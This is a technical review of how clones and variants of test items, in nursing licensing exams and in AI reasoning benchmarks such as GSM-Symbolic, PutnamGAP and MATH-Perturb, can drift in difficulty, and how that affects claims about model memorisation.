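In *Developing Item Variants* (2009), Wendt, Kao and colleagues compared variants with the items they came from, using the US licensing exam for nurses. They wrote 341 usable variants of 72 items. Each variant had a new correct answer, a changed question, a new wrong option or a combination of these changes. At least 400 candidates answered each variant, and the researchers calibrated the items with the Rasch model.

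The variants were 0.17 units harder than their sources on average, but some individual items shifted far more. The standard deviation was 0.96, and the extremes were 2.4 units easier and 5.0 units harder. Nearly all of the average increase came from 33 items that ask candidates to mark several correct options. These became 1.5 units harder on average, enough to lower a candidate's chance of answering correctly from 50 to 18 percent. Without them, the average shift was about 0.03. The 39 calculation items, which are closest to the word problems in AI benchmarks, became slightly easier on average and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

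Wendt and colleagues report that 23 percent of the variants differed significantly in difficulty from their sources, and call the other 77 percent isomorphic, but their own data suggest that the two percentages are reversed. Four hundred answers are enough to estimate an item's difficulty to within about 0.1 units, so a shift of more than roughly 0.3 should be significant. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.96, so about three-quarters of them should be larger than that. The discrepancy is clearest for the item type that became 1.5 units harder, because the paper's table lists only 2 of those 33 variants as significantly changed. Most likely, someone swapped the "yes" and "no" columns, in which case about 77 percent of the variants drifted detectably.

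This is much more drift than in the mathematics studies, which makes sense because a nursing question with a new correct answer tests a different fact, and some facts are better known than others. The variants were still useful to the exam board, since 84 percent passed its quality checks, compared with about 60 percent of ordinary new items.

### Clones of an item that people have seen

Clones can also differ in difficulty because of what the test taker has seen before. *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, 2004) gave 406 American undergraduates the same final test after different preliminary ones. Students did better on final items when the preliminary test had included close variants of them. They presumably remembered how to solve the earlier problem, since its answer would not have helped.

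Bejar and colleagues share this concern and recommend templates whose clones look different from one another but are equally hard. For researchers who use clones to detect memorization, the result means that a variant is not entirely new to a solver who has seen the original. Experience with the original can raise scores on both, and the gap between the two scores measures only the part of that gain that doesn't carry over to the variant.

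### When test makers ignore drift

Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, used simulations to test what happens when a statistical model leaves out variation in the clones' difficulty. They compared four models under several kinds of variation. The choice of model had little effect on the estimates of people's abilities, but it did affect the estimates for the items. Variation that a model didn't account for distorted its other parameters in specific, predictable ways, which test makers could use to identify faulty cloning. The flatter curve of a drifting family is one example. A model that assumes identical siblings can't represent the spread in difficulty, so the family looks less discriminating than its members are.

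Bejar and colleagues found similar results when they simulated adaptive tests of 28 items. They let the difficulty of clones vary around that of their parents, with standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.49 or 0.58. The smallest variation made almost no difference. The larger two made scores less precise, but no condition biased them, meaning that scores weren't too high or too low on average. Bejar and colleagues call this fortunate, because a longer test can make up for lost precision, whereas bias would be harder to correct.

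The finding that drift hardly matters for exams may not carry over to AI benchmarks. The simulation drew each clone's difficulty from a distribution centred on its parent's, so clones were on average as hard as the originals. When a model does worse on variants, that assumption is in dispute. Exam boards can also tolerate a shift in difficulty that affects all the clones, because it leaves the ranking of candidates intact, but the same shift changes the gap between a model's scores on originals and variants.

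Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates whose originals all have difficulty 0, and a model with an ability of 1 has no memory of any item. If the clones' difficulties drift randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effects on individual items largely cancel, and the model's expected accuracy on the clones will usually be within a point or two of the 73 percent it gets on the originals. But if every clone is 0.5 units harder, the model's expected accuracy is lower by the 11 points worked out earlier, and adding templates doesn't reduce that gap.

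The same shift of half a unit also produces gaps of different sizes in different models:

| Ability minus difficulty of the original | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on clones | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 3 |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 1 |

None of these hypothetical models has memorised anything, but anyone who used the gap to measure recall would conclude that the weakest had memorised much more than the strongest.

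Drift can lower a strong model's accuracy even when the clones are no harder on average. A model that solves 95 percent of the originals can gain at most 5 points from easier clones but can lose many more from harder ones. If its clones had the same average difficulty as the originals and the nursing variants' spread of about one unit, its accuracy would drop by about 2 points.

Only data can therefore show whether clones tend to be harder than their originals, and the human studies give a partial answer. Meisner and colleagues compared clones with each other and had no originals. Bejar and colleagues put the difficulties of parents and clones on different scales, so they could show that the same items were relatively hard in both sets but not that the sets were equally hard. Only the nursing study measured the change in difficulty from original to clone, and it found almost no change on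 average after excluding one type of item.

A parent item is also probably easier than the average member of its family, because writers often choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, as in the AIME. Most clones from a template that picks numbers at random will therefore be harder. A test maker can correct for this by giving the parent and its clones to the same group of people and estimating the difference, or by checking for differential item functioning between equally able groups. Meisner and colleagues took the simpler precaution of ruling out any middle coefficient below 30 in the follow-up to their perfect-square items.

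## How are variants of AI reasoning benchmarks made, and what gaps have they shown?

Researchers make variants of benchmark problems by changing them to different degrees. The lightest change replaces labels, as when Maya becomes Tendai or a variable x becomes q. Heavier changes disguise a text by respelling it, draw new numbers, or tell a new story around the old numbers. An edit of a few words can leave a problem looking much the same but make the original method fail. The largest change is to write entirely new problems and match them as a set to an old one. The more a variant differs from the original, the less safely anyone can assume that the two are equally difficult, and researchers have differed widely in how they check this.

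### New names for old symbols

The Putnam competition is a notoriously hard annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, turned 1,051 of its problems, from 1938 to 2024, into a benchmark called PutnamGAP. Each original has five variants, which makes 6,306 items in all. Four of the five change nothing except the names of variables and parameters. OpenAI's model o3 proposed the new names, a program rejected any that the problem already used, and constants such as π stayed as they were. A variable x might become:

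- a meaningful phrase, such as populationDensity
- a few unrelated words, such as walnutVioletTerrace
- a misleading mathematical term, such as primeFieldOrder for an ordinary real number
- a random string, such as xcQ7h2ZfRw9v

A person would surely make more mistakes copying walnutVioletTerrace through a page of algebra than copying x, so identical mathematics doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for people. Hao and colleagues designed the unrelated words to overload working memory, the same problem that made some versions of the Tower of Hanoi harder for people.

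Hao and colleagues tested 18 models, with one attempt per item. About three-quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and another copy of OpenAI's o3 graded these strictly, failing any proof that skipped a step. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when names were replaced with meaningful phrases, 2.7 with unrelated words, 2.9 with misleading terms and 3.2 with random strings. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 78.3 percent of the originals and lost between 3.1 and 5.6 points. o3 gained 1.3 points with meaningful phrases and lost 4.7 with random strings. Hao and colleagues noticed that many models recovered when the instructions told them to restore normal names first, but they didn't test this systematically.

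### Disguised spelling

A typical puzzle in the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, gives words and phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the grammar and translates something new. A language model may already know the language, so *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised 82 of these puzzles by swapping the letters of the foreign words for other letters.

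Swapping letters carelessly would ruin some puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair sound alike, which makes the pattern easier to spot, so each pair has to stay together when the letters change. Experts wrote rules of this kind by hand for every puzzle. They left personal names and English-like loanwords unchanged and removed the language's name and region. A program then generated up to six disguised versions of each puzzle, giving 6,995 question-and-answer pairs including the originals.

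Khouja and colleagues checked the difficulty of their variants more thoroughly than most researchers who build them. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad each examined a set of disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning steps solved them. One thought the disguise made the puzzles slightly harder, and the other that it made no difference.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 172 people. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six fairly easy puzzles, either in its original form or in disguise. Scores averaged 21.7 percent on the originals and 16.0 percent on the disguised versions. This difference was of borderline statistical significance (p was 0.04 on one test and 0.06 on another), and it varied a great deal between puzzles. Scores on the disguised version were 5 points higher for the puzzle about Warlpiri, an Australian language,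 and 16 points lower for the one about Kabyle, spoken in Algeria. Many participants made little progress, since only half scored above the 9 percent that random guessing would have earned. The trial suggests that the disguise makes the puzzles somewhat harder for novices, but it doesn't measure the effect precisely.

Khouja and colleagues offer two explanations. The disguised words may have looked so strange that people tried less hard. People given these words did spend slightly less time before answering. Knowing English may also have helped people solve some of the original puzzles. One included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban".

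The best score among fifteen model versions was about 59 percent on the original puzzles and 48 percent on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 came first. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages and reached 59 points on the Japanese puzzle. Models scored higher on some disguised versions of a few puzzles, including one about Navajo. In a smaller test on five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad, run before the organisers had put them online, scores fell by about as much as in the main test.

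In the paper's main text, models fall from 45 to 37 percent on average on the six puzzles from the human trial. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lose about as much as people did. In the appendix, models fall from 28 to 15 percent on the same puzzles, about twice the human loss. The two averages probably cover different sets of models.

The disguise might also hurt models because they read text in chunks called tokens. Developers derive these from ordinary text, so scrambled words may break into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a weaker multilingual model that scored 8.7 percent on the original puzzles and 5.0 percent on the disguised ones. Making it read one letter at a time did not improve either score.

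### New numbers

The simplest way to test the effect of numbers is to change only the numbers in one easy problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with a puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They made four variations with numbers no larger than 7, so the arithmetic is trivial. They tested each model on each variation at least 30 times under each of several sets of instructions.

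The June 2023 version of GPT-4 almost never solved one of the variations and almost always solved another. It attempted each variation 60 times, too many for luck to explain the difference, and the pattern persisted when the researchers changed the instructions.

To find out whether something more basic was tripping the models up, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote control problems that keep the opening sentence and change the question:

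| Question about Alice's family | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does her brother have? | M + 1 | The full problem |
| How many brothers does her sister have? | N | Understanding the family |
| How many siblings does she have? | N + M | Choosing and doing a sum |
| How many girls are there? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models solved every variation of the controls without large swings. The controls also had the same correct answers as the full problem, so trouble producing a particular number can't explain the swings on the full problem. But the controls show only that each part of the task is easy. The claim that the four variations are equally hard rests on their design, which is persuasive when the numbers are this small.

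Reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their scores still swung between variations. Because the template has no original problem, these results show the spread within one item family, not a gap between an original and its variants. Someone who tested GPT-4 on only one variation could have concluded that it always solves the problem or that it never does, depending on which one they chose.

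Changing the numbers alters a problem much more in university-level mathematics. The fifth PutnamGAP variant gives a problem new constants while keeping the steps of its solution. o3 lists the constants that could change, draws new values for them, writes a solution that follows the original steps in the same order, and then writes a problem to fit that solution. Five copies of o3 check the result. If any rejects it, o3 repairs the variant, which enters the benchmark once all five have approved it twice in a row. People then audited a tenth of the variants and found no substantive errors.

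Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed variant has less than one chance in ten billion of getting past the judges. This estimate is far too optimistic. It assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but they are five copies of one model and probably make some of the same mistakes. It also assumes that a judge approves a flawed variant 4 percent of the time, but that rate comes from an audit of 25 rejected variants, which can reveal only wrong rejections.

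Even a correct variant that follows the original steps can be harder. One of the originals, from 1938, is about a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone on each end, where the cones and the cylinder all have the same height h. For a given surface area S, the solver has to find the shape with the greatest volume. The book's solution relates h to the radius r by squaring an equation:

$$(S - 2\pi r h)^2 = 4\pi^2 r^2 (h^2 + r^2)$$

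Both sides contain the term 4π²r²h², which cancels, so h has a simple formula. If the cones were twice as tall as the cylinder, the h² on the right would become 4h², these terms would no longer cancel, and the solver would have to carry the root of a quadratic equation through the rest of the problem. The solution would follow the same plan, and five judges who checked only that the variant was solvable and correct would be right to approve it.

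The new constants lowered the models' accuracy much more than the new names did. Accuracy fell by 10 points on average across the 18 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4 to 63.5 percent, and the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, from 4.3 to 1.7 percent. For o3, the paper's main results show a fall from 51.5 to 38.6 percent, though its discussion gives 48.8 and 38.5.

### New stories around the same calculation

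Researchers can replace the whole story in an elementary word problem and keep the arithmetic. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this to 100 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths collection. Some prompts gave a model the worked answer and asked for a question to fit it. Others gave it the question and asked for different facts with the same numbers, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. Because the answer stays the same, researchers don't have to work out a new one and can produce fresh variants for every test.

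A program checked that each variant kept the numbers, a language model judged whether the answer still fitted, and the researchers discarded variants too close to the original or to each other. Human annotators then read every remaining variant, checked whether it kept the key numbers and made sense, and rejected about 4 percent, but they weren't asked to compare difficulty.

The study's last step selects for difficulty. Singh and colleagues gave the variants to three models that they did not otherwise test: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. When all three solved a variant, it stayed in the set only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The purpose was to remove variants that were too easy or too little changed. But variants that three models all solve are on the whole easier than the others, so the ones that remain are harder on average. The size of the gap depends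 heavily on how strict this filter is:

| Filter | Variants left | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 |
| Strictest (drop every variant that all three models solved) | 111 | 12.0 |

The paper's main results use the medium filter. With that filter, all 14 model settings did significantly worse on the new stories than on the originals. Without it, 11 of the 14 did.

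Singh and colleagues also stacked new stories on two existing sets of GSM8K variants. One was GSM-Symbolic, which changes names and numbers. The other was GSM-Plus, which rewords problems, changes their arithmetic or inserts irrelevant facts. These are the average gaps from the original 100 problems, again with the medium filter on every set with new stories:

| Change | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
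| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| New names, numbers and story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 |

Stacking the changes lowered scores by 8.3 points, compared with a total of 6.4 when they were made separately, but the filter may explain the difference. For xAI's Grok 3, the gap on the problems with new names, numbers and stories was 2.1 points with no filter, 7.1 with the medium filter and 26.1 with the strictest. Among the newest models, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points on these problems and GPT-5.1 lost 11.8, both with the medium filter and a medium amount of reasoning.

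Singh and colleagues found that some of the variants most models got wrong required an extra step. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun starts with $1,100 and has $11 left. In another, Priya has 1 percent of her money left, so the solver has to work out the $11 first. Other variants mixed dollars and cents, and some models then misread the scale. Rewriting also made some problems easier. One original problem asks what a man earned in April without making clear how many weeks to count, while its variant specifies four.

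### Small edits that defeat the old method

Most variants are meant to keep the original problem's method of solution. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has one variant that keeps the method and one that does not for each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of American high-school competition questions. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote both variants by hand, editing as few words as possible and making sure that the answer changed. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers reviewed each case in which o1-mini's answer differed from the official one.

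In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the solver must find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now also be seated in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of its wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one and gave 1/12.

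Most of the simple changes replace numbers in ways that the annotators judged harmless, and their judgement is the only evidence that the simple versions are as hard as the originals. A new number can also make a hard change if it is so large that listing every case becomes impractical and the solver needs a general formula. The hard versions are harder by design, so they are not isomorphic variants, but they show how much changing a few words can matter.

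Across the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested, accuracy was on average about 2.5 percentage points lower on the simple versions than on the originals, and about 20 points lower on the hard ones. The best model, o1-mini, solved 94.3 percent of the originals, 95.0 percent of the simple versions and 78.5 percent of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0, 62.0 and 39.4 percent, respectively. MAmmoTH2-8B, a small mathematics model that did worst on the originals, solved 12.9 percent of them, 17.9 percent of the simple versions and 7.5 percent of the hard ones. These results were published in February 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

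The 279 problems come from both the training and test portions of MATH. Huang and colleagues note that the drops in accuracy on the simple versions come mainly from the training problems. The most extreme case is MetaMath-13B, another small mathematics model. On the training problems, it solved 32.3 percent of the originals and 7.3 percent of the simple versions. On the test problems, it solved 5.2 percent of the originals and 7.8 percent of the simple versions.

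The researchers also showed models the original problem with its solution just before the variant. This helped nearly all models on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and the net gain was under 5 points for most models.

### New problems matched to an old set

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote from scratch. They share no template with the GSM8K problems. The two sets are meant to be equally hard overall, so only their average scores can be compared.

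The researchers matched the sets by the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. They estimated the steps in each GSM8K problem by counting the calculations marked in its official solution. A writer then saw three GSM8K problems with, say, four steps and wrote a new four-step problem. All problems had to use only the four basic operations and have a positive whole number as the answer. The writers produced 2,108 problems, and 1,375 were left after a second person solved each one independently and a team audited the quality. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, and language models have more trouble with large numbers, so the researchers discarded problems until the distributions of answer size matched as closely as possible.

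Zhang and colleagues tested the match in three ways:

- **Telling the sets apart.** They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and paid them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, when pure guessing would give 20 percent. This shows that the problems look alike, which is weaker than showing that they are equally hard.
- **Solving against the clock.** Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems may be slightly easier, but with so few people the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction.
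- **Testing old models.** They compared scores for two models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data dates from before GSM8K appeared in 2021 and so can't include it. This check is nearly worthless, at least for GPT-2, whose largest version solved 0.9 percent of GSM8K and 0.7 percent of GSM1k. A model that fails almost everything can't show whether one set is harder.

The scores date from April to July 2024 and are now out of date. The largest gap was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small model that fell from 43.7 to 35.7 percent. Many small models had gaps of 4 to 7 points. The leading models of the time had almost none. GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent on the old set and 92.9 on the new one, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new one.

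Some of the gaps changed when Zhang and colleagues reran every model with different worked examples before each question and a slightly different answer format. The gap for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 18.7 percent of GSM8K and did 3.1 points better on the new problems. With the second, it solved 76.0 percent of GSM8K and did 6.4 points worse on the new problems. The researchers report that the same families of models tended to have gaps with both prompts.

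### Gaps by kind of change

The newest model tested in these six studies is GPT-5.1, and developers have since released stronger ones. In the table, each arrow goes from accuracy on the original problems to accuracy on the variants. The rows differ partly because they cover different problems and models.

| Change | Benchmark and year of paper | Check on difficulty | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
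| Variables become random strings | PutnamGAP, 2025 | None; the mathematics is identical | GPT-4o mini: 4.3% → 3.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 78.3% → 72.9% |
| Letters swapped in foreign words | LINGOLY-TOO, 2026 | Trial with 172 people; two expert auditors | Aya-23-35B: 8.7% → 5.0% | Best scores: 59% → 48% |
| New small numbers in one template | Alice in Wonderland, 2026 | Numbers up to 7; control problems | Many models: near 0% | GPT-4 (June 2023): near 0% to near 100%, depending on the numbers |
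| New constants, same solution steps | PutnamGAP, 2025 | Only correctness, by AI judges and a human audit | GPT-4o mini: 4.3% → 1.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 78.4% → 63.5% |
| New story, same calculation | GSM-SEM, 2026 | Only quality, by AI and people; the filter favours harder variants | GPT-4.1 mini: 2.7 points lower | GPT-5.1: 4.5 points lower |
| New names, numbers and story | GSM-SEM, 2026 | As above | GPT-4.1 mini: 6.8 points lower | GPT-5.1: 11.8 points lower |
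| Small edit, same method | MATH-Perturb, 2025 | Annotators' judgement | MAmmoTH2-8B: 12.9% → 17.9% | o1-mini: 94.3% → 95.0% |
| Small edit, old method fails | MATH-Perturb, 2025 | Harder by design | MAmmoTH2-8B: 12.9% → 7.5% | o1-mini: 94.3% → 78.5% |
| Entirely new problems | GSM1k, 2024 | Matched steps and answer sizes; timed test with 14 people | GPT-2 XL: 0.9% → 0.7% | GPT-4o: 93.1% → 92.9% |

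## Did the GSM-Symbolic variants keep the difficulty of the originals?

The GSM-Symbolic variants probably did not keep the difficulty of the originals for small language models. Researchers at Apple made the 5,000 variants from 100 GSM8K problems, and the numbers in them tend to be larger than those in the originals. Most models did worse on the variants. Two other teams have since reanalysed the results to find out how much of the drop was due to chance and how much to harder arithmetic, and one of them ran most of the models again.

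### Templates and scores

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 randomly chosen problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, listed the allowed values, and wrote conditions that every variant had to meet, such as a division giving a whole number. They kept the number ranges close to those in GSM8K to test reasoning rather than arithmetic.

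A program confirmed that each template's text contained none of the original values, and that those values met the template's conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers then read ten variants from each template. After testing the models, they reviewed any variant that fewer than two models had solved. These checks catch broken problems, but they don't show whether a variant is as hard as its original.

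Each template produced 50 clones. The researchers arranged them as 50 tests of 100 problems, with one clone from every template in each test, and gave them to 25 models. Before each problem, a model saw eight worked examples. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy on 100 originals | Average accuracy on clones | Standard deviation across the 50 tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
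| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the clones, and the median gap was 5.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate solution steps from their training data. They based this partly on results from harder versions of the benchmark, including GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each problem.

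GSM-Symbolic also tested variants that changed only the names or only the numbers. Scores stayed close to those on the originals when the names changed, but fell more when the numbers changed. The larger drop could be due to models having memorised the original answers, which only new numbers change, or to harder arithmetic.

### How much a score on 100 problems varies by chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 tests, which differed only in names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best test than on its worst. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied in a blog post that chance alone would produce a spread like this. They later revised the post as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

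Suppose a model has an 82.1 percent chance of solving any clone. The number it solves out of 100 then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a weighted coin, and has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.821 \times 0.179} \approx 3.8$$

Mirzadeh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini, slightly below this. Among 50 such tests, the highest score is typically about 4.5 standard deviations, or 17 points, above the lowest, so a 15-point difference is unsurprising.

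The observed spread is smaller than the binomial formula predicts for nearly every model. For Llama3-8b-instruct it is 2.9, against a predicted 4.4. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to some templates being harder for a model than others, whereas the formula assumes the same chance of success on all of them. If the model's chance on template *t* is *p*<sub>t</sub>, the variance of its score is the sum of *p*<sub>t</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>) over the templates, which for a given average chance is largest when all the chances are equal. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a pupil who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problem. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores 50 percent every time, while the binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 problems.

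### One original against 50 clones

The average score on the 5,000 clones has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, since it covers 50 tests with a standard deviation of 3.4. But each family has just one original, so the 100 originals amount to a single test. Even if they were ordinary members of their families, their score could easily be 3 or 4 points above or below the family average. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval, which Ivanova and colleagues use, runs from about 80 to 93 percent. That range includes the 82.1 percent on the clones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

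Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the originals as exact and tests whether the clones' average differs from it. On that test, Phi-3.5-mini's gap of 5.9 points is 12 standard errors wide, and the p-value is far below 0.001. If we instead treat the originals as a 51st test, the standard error of the gap rises to 3.4 points, and luck alone would put a test that far above the average roughly one time in 20. By the same calculation, luck is a poor explanation for some other models' gaps. A gap as large as Gemma2-9b-it's would arise by luck less than one time in 100, and one as large as Phi-2's less than one time in 500.

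Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual problems, so they used Fisher's exact test, which treats the originals and the clones as two unrelated sets of questions. The difference was significant for four of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the clones, and Llama3-8b did better. The test is too cautious because it relies on the binomial spread, which is larger than the real one. For example, the difference for Gemma2-9b-it is not significant under this test.

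Ivanova and colleagues also tested models together. Because versions of one model tend to behave alike, they picked two groups of seven less closely related models and applied a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences are consistently in one direction. The p-value was 0.047 for the group with the largest model from each family and 0.078 for the group with the smallest. They call this weak evidence that models do worse on the clones.

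### A template that excludes its own original

Ivanova and colleagues also had a reason to think the clones were harder. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) print only one template in full in the conference version of their paper. It comes from a problem in which Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

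| Quantity | Original | Range in the template | Range that Ivanova and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 4 to 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 10 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 4 to 40 |

The template can't produce the original problem, and every clone has a larger total and answer than the original. The template still passed the automatic check, apparently because its only listed condition is that the four kinds of toy add up to the total, and the original numbers meet that condition.

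To estimate how much the larger numbers might lower accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain additions such as 147 + 562 and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and carries. They then applied it to the three operations in Sophie's problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three right was 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with their own. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual gap of 5.9. The difference was only 0.8 points for Llama3-8b-instruct, which had shown no drop.

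This is suggestive, but the estimate comes from one template out of 100, and the formula probably exaggerates Phi-3.5-mini's errors. It gives the model a 4.5 percent chance of failing at sums as easy as 31 + 8. If the model made mistakes that often, arithmetic errors alone would account for about all of its failures on the originals, leaving almost none caused by misreading a problem or choosing the wrong operation.

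### The reply from Mirzadeh and colleagues

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they hold a "fundamentally different philosophical view of reasoning". In their view, someone who has truly understood a problem solves it every time, apart from rare slips, rather than with some probability.

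Mirzadeh and colleagues apply this to the clones in which only the names changed, so harder arithmetic can't explain the results. They assume that a true reasoner should either solve the original and every renamed clone or fail them all. Gemma2-9b solved some renamed clones and failed others from the same template, even when it had solved the original. The researchers leave it to readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions, and concede that they should have stated their own more clearly in the first version.

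The expectation is reasonable for names, since people solve a river-crossing puzzle about elves roughly as easily as one about missionaries. So the reply supports the claim that these models are unreliable in a way that a competent adult isn't. But it doesn't show whether the clones with new numbers were as hard as the originals, and most of the drop occurred on those clones. Inconsistency also doesn't imply memorisation, because a model can make careless mistakes on problems it has never seen.

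### Rerunning the models

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the 25 models on the same originals and clones. They left out OpenAI's four models, mainly because of cost, and one Microsoft model that they couldn't get to work. The scores they got differ from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the clones. They suspect that developers had updated some models or that small details of the prompt differed.

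A simpler explanation fits the largest differences. In the results table of Mirzadeh and colleagues, five pairs of models have identical scores on the clones, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation. Each pair consists of a base model and a version that the developer tuned to follow instructions. Two different models would hardly ever match so exactly, so someone probably entered the tuned model's results in both rows. The rerun supports this:

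| Model | Originals, 2024 | Clones, 2024 | Originals, rerun | Clones, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b (base) | 61.0% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-7b (base) | 50.0% | 25.6% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-7b-it (tuned) | 33.0% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 22.8% |

In the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, Llama3-8b was the only model that did significantly better on the clones. In the rerun it did 7.6 points worse on them, so the reported gain is almost certainly an error in the table. The largest drop, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, is almost certainly another error in the table, because the gap in the rerun was 0.3 points. Without these two results, only two of the four significant differences remain, and both are drops.

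The two teams also got different gaps for models whose scores don't look copied. Phi-2's gap was 11.6 points in the first study and 20.3 in the rerun. Llama3-8b-instruct, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had identified as having a negligible drop, lost 7.1 points in the rerun.

### A model of the gap

Długosz and colleagues had an answer to every problem, so they could compare each original with its own clones. For each language model, they fitted a generalised linear mixed model, which they write as Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id). In full, it is

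$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a clone. The term *u*<sub>t</sub> is a separate adjustment for each template, like a family's difficulty in the models that exam boards use. It is called a random effect because the statistical model treats the 100 templates as a sample from a larger population. The coefficient β₁ is a fixed effect, a single shift that applies to all the clones. If β₁ is zero, clones are on average as hard for the AI model as their originals.

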